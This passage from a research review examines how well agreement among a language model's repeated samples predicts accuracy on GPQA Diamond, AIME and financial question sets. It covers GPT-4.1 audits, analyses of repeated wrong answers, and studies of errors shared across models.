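All of Bahuguna's results come from one benchmark and two small models. The Llama results are particularly weak evidence because the model's single-sample accuracy was 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model is mostly guessing, agreement among its samples reflects little knowledge. The result on answer letters comes from Qwen alone because too many answers were cut off in the planned repeat with another model.

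He also tried to include reasoning models but did not have the budget to. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, spent its entire allowance of 4,096 tokens on hidden reasoning and gave no answer on any of the eight questions he tried. His data therefore don't show whether longer reasoning changes the link between agreement and accuracy. GPT-4.1's results on the same questions give a better idea of the effect of greater ability.

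The latest version of the paper withdraws its original explanation that confidence does not track correctness on these questions. Bahuguna had based it partly on a second stopping rule, which used the average uncertainty over all tokens of a solution and also failed to improve on voting. A solution averages about 600 tokens and the answer is only one of them, so the rule mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The answer letter is the right place to measure uncertainty, but Qwen's uncertainty there is nearly always close to zero. Neither finding explains why so many samples agree on a wrong answer, and Bahuguna leaves that question open.

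The wrong options may explain part of the agreement, since GPQA's writers made them plausible and many samples can choose the same plausible option. The order of the options may also contribute. Bahuguna shuffled the options once per question and kept that order for all samples, so a model that favours the first option when unsure would tend to give the same answer each time, regardless of the science. Reshuffling the options for every sample would show how much of the agreement depends on their order.

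## GPT-4.1 on graduate science and competition mathematics

Bahuguna tested only two small models. Ding collected many more samples, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The study covers AIME as well as GPQA Diamond, so it also shows what happens to agreement when a wrong answer can be any of nearly a thousand numbers instead of one of three letters.

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is no longer a strong model. Its plurality answers on GPQA Diamond were right 48% of the time, while the 16 mostly newer models in *VeRA* (2026) averaged 79%. The results therefore describe questions that were hard for the tested models.

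### How Ding collected the samples

Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew the samples. Each took about 25 questions from each benchmark and sampled 50 answers to every question under each of two conditions, at a temperature of 1. Eighteen people compared nano with mini, 17 compared mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and 18 compared mini with the full GPT-4.1. This produced 265,000 samples in 5,300 *runs*, where a run is the 50 samples that one person drew for one question under one condition. On average, two or three people sampled the same question under the same condition.

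The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of the model answered. Because the prompts varied, a wrong answer that keeps coming up across participants is unlikely to be caused by one prompt's wording. But when two runs of the same question disagree, the cause could be chance, the prompts or a change in the model, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

### How well vote share tracked accuracy

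Ding calculated the Spearman correlation between vote share and whether the plurality answer was right. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the mini row shows the range across three groups of participants.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.64) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.75) |
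| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) | 0.31 (0.13 to 0.45) |

The intervals are wide for such a large number of samples because Ding clustered them by person. The 450 runs behind each GPT-4.1 figure aren't independent, since all the runs by one person share that person's prompts and any faults in them. An ordinary interval would ignore this. To imitate repeating the study with other people, Ding drew 53 people at random from the original 53, allowing repeats, then drew questions in the same way from each person's set and recalculated the correlation. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 2,000 repetitions. If a correlation depends on a few people's prompts, it varies a lot between repetitions and the interval is wide.

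Ignoring this kind of dependence can change a study's conclusions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied panels of language models that judge other models' answers. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant under a test that treated every vote as independent but not under one that allowed for correlated votes.

Clustering by person doesn't account for several people sampling the same questions, so Ding also calculated intervals by resampling the questions. All twelve correlations stay above zero under both methods. Vote share carries information about accuracy on these questions, though not much on GPQA.

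AUROC allows a fairer comparison between the two benchmarks. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated it from Ding's released data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For GPT-4.1, vote share had an AUROC of 0.61 on GPQA and 0.74 on AIME. The figures were 0.68 and 0.85 for GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.62 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1 nano. Vote share separated right from wrong answers better on AIME for all three models, although AIME was the harder test for them. Del and colleagues found the same order with reasoning models.

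GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the least informative vote share on both benchmarks. The correlation between its vote share and accuracy was 0.15 lower than mini's on GPQA and 0.21 lower on AIME, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Ding chose to focus on this comparison after earlier analyses, which makes it weaker evidence than a pre-registered test. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on the same questions, scoring 48% against 52% on GPQA and 17% against 24% on AIME.

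This matters for systems that use agreement to decide which model should answer. Ding simulated one that passes a question to a larger model when the smaller model's samples disagree. The system was right at most 36% of the time, compared with 34% when passing questions on at random and 40% when using mini for everything.

Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised single-sample accuracy by about seven percentage points on both benchmarks. Among GPQA answers with a vote share of at least 0.8, the proportion that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. The correlation between vote share and accuracy on GPQA rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the interval for that rise includes zero when Ding clusters by person. On AIME, the correlation hardly changed.

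Other measures of confidence were not clearly better than vote share at predicting accuracy. On 50 GPQA questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with mini's vote share, 0.21 with the confidence the model stated in words, and 0.19 with the probability it gave to its own answer being true. All three correlations had wide margins of error.

### The two benchmarks side by side

For the full GPT-4.1, the two benchmarks look very different.

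| GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average vote share | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Plurality answers right | 48% | 17% |
| AUROC of vote share | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.41 | 0.30 |

On GPQA, 77% of runs had a vote share of at least 0.8, and the plurality answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). These figures imply that about 83% of correct plurality answers had a vote share that high, as did about 71% of incorrect ones. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds of being correct by only about 1.2.

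Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that all 50 samples gave the same letter in half of GPT-4.1's GPQA runs, and that 41% of these unanimous answers were wrong. From their figures, the average vote share works out to about 0.87 for wrong plurality answers and about 0.92 for right ones, so a vote-share threshold would be hard to place between them.

A user would get more warning on AIME, where GPT-4.1's plurality answer was wrong in 83% of runs but the average vote share was only 0.46. Even so, the errors were far from random. If 50 answers were picked at random from a thousand numbers, the top vote share would usually be only 0.02 or 0.04. Wrong plurality answers on AIME must have had an average share of at least 0.35, since it would be that high even if every right answer had been unanimous. Some of this agreement may come from outputs without a readable answer, which Ding counted as wrong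 and often found among the AIME errors.

### Is it the format or the difficulty?

GPT-4.1 was less accurate on AIME than on GPQA, and when it was wrong, its samples disagreed much more often on AIME. Errors may scatter more as problems get harder, but the two benchmarks also use different answer formats, which can produce the same pattern.

Two samples might make different mistakes in a multiple-choice physics problem and arrive at 3.1 and 3.6. If the closest option to both is 3.4, they will probably choose the same letter and count as agreeing, even though their reasoning had little in common. On AIME, two different mistakes would usually lead to different integers and count as disagreement.

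*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) helps to separate the two explanations by measuring how often two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with reasoning mode switched off. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options, and AMC is the contest that leads to AIME.

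| Benchmark | Format | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MATH (500 problems) | open | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| AMC | open | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| AIME | open | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers would match 33% of the time with four options and 11% of the time with ten. The observed rates are almost the same for both formats, so the number of options seems to matter little. The rate drops sharply between multiple-choice and open-answer questions. One likely reason is that multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, but the open-answer sets are also all mathematics, so the subject may contribute too.

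Within the open-answer sets, these models' wrong samples agree less often on the harder contests. Their errors appear to scatter more as the mathematics gets harder, which would help vote share remain a useful warning. But the difference may also reflect the form of the answers, because AIME answers range up to 999, while many MATH answers are small numbers or simple expressions, so different mistakes can lead to the same answer.

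A better test would ask the same questions with and without answer options. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) ran a similar test, but it compared a model's answers in eight languages instead of repeated samples. Without options, the agreement expected by chance fell from about 0.25 to below 0.01, and the observed agreement fell too.

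Removing the options also makes a question harder, because the model can no longer recognise the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models did worse on the same news questions without options. Some questions also make no sense without the options. Annotators for *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) checked for this in a sample of GPQA Diamond questions, so a careful comparison with and without options is possible on that benchmark.

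A model can repeat the same wrong answer even when a question has no options to choose from. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several reworded versions of the same finance questions and measured how consistent the answers were. On questions that required a calculation from financial tables and had no options, 271 of 327 errors (83%) were highly consistent, compared with 377 of 630 (60%) on a multiple-choice set of exam questions for market analysts. Their measure compares answers across reworded questions instead of repeated samples. The models may have repeated some wrong numbers because they read the wrong row of a table.

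### Confident errors that recur

Because nobody had recorded the model versions, Ding repeated part of the study with one known version each of GPT-4.1 and mini, using a single prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, with an average vote share of 0.89 against mini's 0.82, but again no more accurate, as both answered 48% of the questions correctly. The participants' prompts and changing model versions therefore do not explain GPT-4.1's greater consistency.

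The repeat doesn't settle whether GPT-4.1's vote share predicts accuracy less well than mini's. The correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, and a difference of that size on 48 questions could easily be due to chance.

Many confident errors recurred no matter who ran the model. On 28% of GPQA questions, everyone who tried GPT-4.1 got a wrong plurality answer with a vote share of at least 0.8. On 50%, at least one person did. Some questions had only one run, so "everyone" is occasionally a single person. But Ding also describes two questions where the correct answer was B and everyone got C, including people using different versions of the model.

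A few of these may not be the model's mistakes. Ding found some questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the models consistently gave a different answer from the key. If the key is wrong, a unanimous correct answer counts as a confident error.

Bahuguna's results don't show how much agreement on GPQA depends on the order of the options. Ding tested this on 48 questions, drawing 50 samples in the original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's plurality answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on only 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its text was.

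A high vote share in one fixed order can therefore overstate how consistently a model chooses the same answer content. Shuffling the options between samples would make some of this instability show up as disagreement, without requiring more samples. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options, but with so few questions this may be largely chance. A bias toward certain letters wouldn't explain the drop by itself, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order.

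Ding also ran an exploratory comparison of three Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples per question. Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest average vote share (0.94), but 36% of its answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. This looks like the pattern seen in GPT-4.1.

The evidence is thin, though. Opus answered 58% of the 48 questions correctly and Sonnet 63%, a difference of two questions. Both scores are also surprisingly low, given that *VeRA* lists 81% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode. Either the questions were unusually hard or asking for direct answers lowered the scores. The Claude models often chose the same wrong options as GPT-4.1, and researchers have since found shared errors among newer models too.

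### How much agreement independent votes reproduce

When 80% of the samples in a run give the same wrong answer, the model may simply give that answer about 80% of the time, whoever asks. Alternatively, something about that particular run, such as its prompt, may have drawn the samples together. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement the first explanation covers. Their method works like this:

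1. Take a run whose plurality answer is wrong and set it aside.
2. Use the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and how often it gives each wrong one.
3. Simulate many new runs of 50 samples, drawing each sample independently with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated runs in which a wrong answer wins, and calculate their average vote share.

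They do this for every wrong run that has at least one other run to compare with, then divide the average simulated vote share by the average actual share to get the *coverage*. Setting each run aside in the first step keeps it from being used to predict itself.

Suppose three people each sample 50 answers to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, and each gets C 40 times and A 10 times. Whichever run we set aside, we estimate from the other two that the model answers C 80% of the time. The simulated runs have an average vote share of 0.8, the same as the run we set aside, so the coverage is 100%.

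Suppose no sample gets an open-answer question right. The first person gets the answer 84 in 30 of 50 samples, the second gets 120 in 30 and the third gets 36 in 30. Everyone's other 20 samples are scattered, so each run has a vote share of 0.6. If we set the first run aside, the other two suggest that the model answers 120 in 30% of samples, 36 in another 30% and 84 never. In the simulated runs, 120 and 36 split the vote, and the winner's average share is only about 0.34. The coverage is 0.34/0.6, or 57%. The rest of the agreement comes from an answer that is common in one person's samples but not in anyone else's.

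The first example is the worst case for a user, because everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer with a vote share of 0.8. High coverage means that the model consistently favors one particular wrong answer, which makes the error systematic. In the second example, a user who tried another prompt would at least see the answer change. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call the agreement that the simulation reproduces "mechanical", which can make it sound less harmful than it is.

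These are the results for the GPT-4.1 family:

| Model | Coverage on GPQA Diamond | Coverage on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 69% |

A simpler simulation, in which wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong answers, reproduces only 34% to 55% of the agreement. So most of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers comes from the model's tendency to choose particular options on particular questions, and it persists across people and prompts. This fits the recurring errors that Ding found. It doesn't explain why the model chooses those options, which could be due to its training data, a cleverly written option or a mistake in the answer key.

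The team then repeated the analysis on five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. This time they drew the samples themselves, using the same setup throughout and four runs of 32 samples per question. Coverage was between 100% and 106% for every model on both benchmarks. It can exceed 100% because the second step estimates the model's preferences from a limited number of samples, and random errors in those estimates look like extra preferred answers. The team found the same small excess when they generated artificial data with known preferences.

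### Prompts or model family

We should expect coverage near 100% from the second setup, so this contrast need not reflect a difference between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models. If all samples of a question are independent draws from the same distribution, four runs can differ only by chance, and the simulation must reproduce their agreement. The open-weight result mainly confirms that the samples were independent, as Bay and Yearick's comparison of sampling sessions did for another model.

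All the GPT-4.1 figures come from runs by different people using different prompts, so each run could have its own distribution of answers. The open-weight figures all come from a single setup. Zhang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference completely confounds the effect of the prompts with the effect of the model family. Running GPT-4.1 several times with one fixed prompt would separate the two effects.

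The prompts seem the more likely cause. When the researchers let the simulated preferences vary from run to run, the simulation produced 138% to 210% of the actual agreement on AIME. Variation between runs could therefore easily account for the missing agreement, but such a large overshoot also means the simulation models that variation poorly.

When two people ran GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA question, their runs had different plurality answers 40% of the time. Even when one run had a vote share of at least 0.98, the other had a different plurality answer in 17% of cases. Rewording the prompt can therefore expose some confident errors that more samples with the same prompt would miss.

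The corresponding figures for AIME are harder to believe. The winning answer changed in 82% of pairs, and in 78% even when the first run had a vote share of at least 0.84. Yet about three quarters of mini's AIME answers with the highest agreement were right. Both results can hold only if the second person's run usually failed on questions that the first person's run had solved almost every time. The analysis compares AIME answers as text, so some of the changes could be the same number written differently, such as 025 and 25. Such mismatches would also lower the coverage on AIME.

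Coverage doesn't move steadily with difficulty either. On AIME it was lowest for mini, which was right in 26% of its samples, higher for the full GPT-4.1 (12%), and higher still for nano (16%). The open-weight models had single-sample accuracies on AIME from 1% to 22%, and all had coverage close to 100%. The lower coverage on AIME than on GPQA is therefore poor evidence that errors become less systematic on harder problems.

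### The hardest questions and the highest agreement

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also sorted the questions into five groups by the model's own accuracy and compared voting with a single sample in each group. In the hardest groups, voting usually made no difference or lowered accuracy. On the GPQA questions that nano got right in about 13% of samples, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points. On those that mini got right in about 5% of samples when reasoning step by step, voting lowered accuracy by 5 points, to zero. Much of this follows from sorting the questions by the model's own failures.

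Grouping runs by vote share avoids this problem because it doesn't use the answer key. The next table compares all plurality answers with those in the fifth of runs with the highest agreement. On GPQA, this group is sometimes larger than a fifth because so many runs were unanimous.

| Model | GPQA: all | GPQA: highest agreement | AIME: all | AIME: highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 55% | 23% | 59% |
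| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 74% | 31% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 83% | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 59% | 17% | 42% |

Agreement is more strongly linked to accuracy on AIME than on GPQA for every model. For the full GPT-4.1, being in the highest-agreement group multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.5 on AIME and about 1.6 on GPQA. But so few of its AIME answers were right overall that most of those in the highest-agreement group were still wrong.

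Unlike the full GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini was equally accurate on both benchmarks for the answers with the highest agreement, even though far fewer of its AIME answers were right overall. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better on AIME, which made up for the lower overall accuracy for mini but not for the full model. A user who saw only the two models' vote shares could not have known this and would probably have trusted the more consistent model.

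## Stronger models and the errors they repeat

As a model improves, its remaining errors come from a shrinking set of hard questions. Vote share can flag those errors only if the wrong answers still mostly differ from sample to sample. The audit of GPT-4.1 gave some reason to doubt that they do, because the largest model in that family was the most consistent but not the most accurate.

### Repeated errors in larger models

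Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models of different sizes repeat a wrong answer. They took each model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The answers were free text, so another language model compared them in pairs and treated two answers as the same if each implied the other.

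This definition is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will match in only about one case in five. At 95% they match in 46% of cases, and at 99% in 86%. Many errors that Tan and colleagues class as inconsistent would have a vote share of about 0.9 and mislead a user nearly as badly as consistent ones.

The tests covered five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

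An invented example shows what this does to agreement as a warning sign.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all samples agree | 450 | 720 |
| Right, some samples differ | 150 | 80 |
| Wrong, some samples differ | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong, all samples agree | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that come with some disagreement | 75% | 50% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 18% | 12% |

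The larger model's unanimous answers are more likely to be right, because it answers more questions correctly every time. But disagreement among its samples reveals only half of its errors, down from three quarters. Someone who checks only how often unanimous answers are right could therefore miss that the remaining errors are harder to detect from disagreement.

Totals like these don't show what happened to individual questions. The larger model may repeat the same 100 errors as the smaller one, or it may correct some of them and repeat a single wrong answer on other questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues don't establish the causes, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training on example answers.

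Larger models don't consistently repeat the same errors more often. Althoubi measured how often a model's wrong samples matched on GPQA Diamond. The rate rose from 0.62 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.72 for the 27-billion-parameter version, and from 0.66 to 0.72 with size in the Olmo 3 family, but it fell slightly with size in the Qwen3 family. Each rate covers only questions that the model gets wrong at least twice, so the larger model's rate comes from a different and usually smaller set of questions.

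*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models using a catalogue of clinician-validated medical mistakes, presenting the same clinical situation in different forms. Among models with similar medical benchmark scores, the more self-consistent ones repeated the known mistakes more often. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how prone the model was to mistakes on that concept. Consistency may therefore help in choosing between models, but not in deciding which of one model's answers to trust.

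### Testing agreement on errors chosen for their agreement

Tan and colleagues also tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. One of these, *semantic entropy*, is closely related to vote share. It involves drawing ten samples, grouping them by meaning and computing −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the fraction of samples in each group. The result is zero if all the samples agree and rises as they spread over more groups, so a high value suggests an error.

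For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. Across four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so the method did about as well as chance or worse.

The way the test was built makes a low AUROC on self-consistent errors almost inevitable. Each of these errors was included because 15 samples agreed on it, so ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too. Its entropy is then zero, and no right answer can have a lower value. If a fraction *f* of right answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the errors, and the rest are wrongly ranked as less certain. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is *f*/2. We would expect the observed 0.46 if 92% of right answers were unanimous. The opposite selection raises the 0.88 on inconsistent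 errors, which were included because their samples disagreed.

The share of errors that are self-consistent is more informative. If both tests use the same right answers, the AUROC for all errors is the average of the two values, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. With values of 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for the others, it would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were, and 0.54 if four fifths were. So semantic entropy can lose most of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as a model improves, simply because the model has stopped making the errors that were easy to detect.

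In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) point out the same circularity in their own results. They asked four small models each factual question three times and sorted the wrong answers by whether at least two of the three matched. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower on the repeated errors than on the others. But the measure used to sort the errors had a correlation of at least 0.94 in absolute value with the detector, so the two were almost the same measurement.

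They then replaced the detector with one that compares the wording of the full responses, and the gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29. This is better evidence, but it still measures variation among the same three samples. For one model, they also drew 18 samples per question, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap averaged 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. This test used only 50 questions from each set.

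Methods that don't compare samples provide a fairer test. Tan and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B's SciQ answers by the probability the model gave to each being true, and the AUROC was 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A *probe*, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations, scored 0.92 and 0.79. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to tell from right answers, but the difference is much smaller than semantic entropy suggests.

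The measured share of repeated errors depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. When Darshan and colleagues matched answers by shared words, 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on TriviaQA were repeated. When they required each answer to imply the other, the share fell to 42%, and on PopQA it fell from 59% to 23%. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used an even stricter test and found that about 12% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, were identical in all ten runs. Percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable. The trend that Tan and colleagues found is more convincing because they applied one rule to all nine models.

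### GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions

The models in those studies are small or old by current standards. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. The models answered about 91% correctly. Two of the sets are the table calculations (FinQA) and the market analysts' exam (CMT) mentioned earlier, and the other two are levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam.

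To measure consistency, the researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing or translating the question, or adding irrelevant text. For each kind of alteration, they made three versions and compared the answers to these with the answer to the original, for four answers in all. One kind of alteration reverses the question's meaning, so the correct answer changes too.

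As the runs of GPT-4.1 mini showed, rewording a question can expose errors that resampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from errors that recur under any phrasing. If rephrasing produces the right answer, the model could already give it without more training or information. Four answers are a small sample for identifying errors that recur under any phrasing, since a wrong answer with an 80% chance of appearing each time would appear in all four 41% of the time.

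Of the 2,014 errors that Zhang and colleagues recorded, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8. But 90% of all answers also reached that level, and most of those were right.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

A user who accepted only the highly consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Low consistency multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 5.3, but high consistency multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 1.5. Disagreement is much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than agreement is that it is right, which supports the cautious use of agreement that Wang and colleagues first suggested.

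Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern is robust because the number of consistent errors hardly changes when they raise the threshold. Most of that stability comes from the scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the four answers' entropy to its maximum. It equals 1 if all four agree and 0.59 if three agree, with no value in between. Any threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore selects the same multiple-choice answers.

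They also report that 78% of the consistent errors were identical across all versions of the question. That is 942 errors, exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets. Apparently, all the multiple-choice errors counted as identical, as the scoring requires, and none of the 271 from FinQA did. The FinQA answers were probably judged consistent under a looser rule.

### Harder questions or different questions

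The share of high-consistency errors varies a lot between the four sets. The error rates in this table are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts.

| Question set | Error rate | Errors with high consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 7.9% | 248 of 515 (48%) |
| CFA Level 2 | 8.9% | 317 of 542 (58%) |
| CMT | 9.1% | 377 of 630 (60%) |
| FinQA | 9.0% | 271 of 327 (83%) |

Comparing CFA Levels 1 and 2 provides little evidence about whether errors become more systematic as questions get harder for these models. Level 2 requires longer calculations, but the models get it wrong only slightly more often than Level 1. FinQA is no harder for them than CMT, and its high share of systematic errors may come from its open answers or from the way they were scored.

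The 23,170 observations also make the evidence look larger than it is, because they all come from 800 questions. A model with an 8% error rate misses about 16 questions in a set of 200, and each of those can appear up to 30 times in that model's results because the study used ten kinds of alteration and three experimental set-ups. A few questions that models repeatedly get wrong could account for the ten-point gap between the CFA levels. The study compared two models of similar strength, so it can't show whether the share of consistent errors rises as models improve.

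How often a model repeats an error may depend more on why a question is hard than on how hard it is. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions with slightly different prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same when the prompt changed. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, a much larger share of answers varied, although many of the models had similar accuracy on both. A popular falsehood in the training data can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time, whereas a model that has no relevant knowledge is more likely to guess.

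The method may have increased this contrast. For TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, but for Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, which could disturb the answers more. A comparison within Med-HALT avoids this problem. Llama-2-13B-Chat and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, but shuffling changed the older model's answer on 61% of questions and the newer model's on only 31%. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate on the same questions but differ greatly in how often they repeat their errors.

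### Whether different models repeat the same errors

If each model had its own repeated errors, a user could expose many of them by asking a second model. Studies of whether models share errors appear to disagree, partly because they measure overlap in different ways. For example, suppose model A is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and model B on 10. Both are wrong on 6 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 4 of those.

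| Measure of overlap | Result |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, as a share of model A's errors | 20% |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions that at least one model misses | 17% |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions that both models miss | 67% |
| Questions that both models miss, compared with the number expected if errors were independent | 3 times |

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They conclude that such errors are mostly specific to one model. But 9.6% is probably far higher than chance, because two models that err independently in free text would rarely give the same wrong answer.

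Zhang and colleagues instead compare the overlap in errors with the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 cases, 3.5 times the expected 45. This is compatible with the 9.6%, because even a small share of one model's errors can be several times the expected number.

The 3.5 ratio also compares two different kinds of count, since the 159 cases include only consistent errors but the expected 45 covers shared errors of any kind. Counting all errors on both sides gives 282 shared cases, or 6.3 times the expected number. Even the higher ratio doesn't prove that the models share misconceptions, because the calculation treats every question as equally hard. Two models will be wrong together more often than it predicts if they struggle with the same questions, or if the answer key is wrong.

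If the two models were equally accurate, 45 expected cases would mean that each was wrong about 10% of the time and that, when one was wrong, the other was also wrong nearly two thirds of the time. That rough share is far above 9.6%, but it includes any errors on the same question, while Tan and colleagues counted only cases where both models repeated the same wrong answer in every sample.

Part of the difference may still be real, because stronger models seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a test where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. More accurate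 models matched more often, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture and similar size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each model only with models of similar ability from other developers.

These studies of many models used one answer per question from each model, so they don't show whether the errors that models share are also the ones each model repeats. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used five samples per model on GPQA Diamond. It measured how often two samples from different models gave the same wrong answer, among pairs where at least one was wrong. The rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across pairs of models, so how much a second model helps depends greatly on which model is added.

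Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority of them would be right on more than 99% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a vote among 15 real models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

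A second model can help detect errors even without voting. Tan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B process the answers that Llama-3.1-8B had given and trained a second probe on Qwen's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Unlike vote share, this method needs answers already marked right or wrong.

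## Long reasoning and multi-step tasks

Most questions in the studies of repeated errors take only a few steps to answer. Harder problems usually take more steps. A model may write pages of reasoning or carry out dozens of actions, and two samples can diverge at any step. If long tasks make a model's wrong answers differ from sample to sample, a low vote share would still be a useful warning on many of the problems that people can't check.

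Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program. They asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Although they weren't studying voting, they compared repeated attempts at the same task, so their results bear directly on how much agreement to expect among wrong answers.

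### Bias and variance in repeated answers

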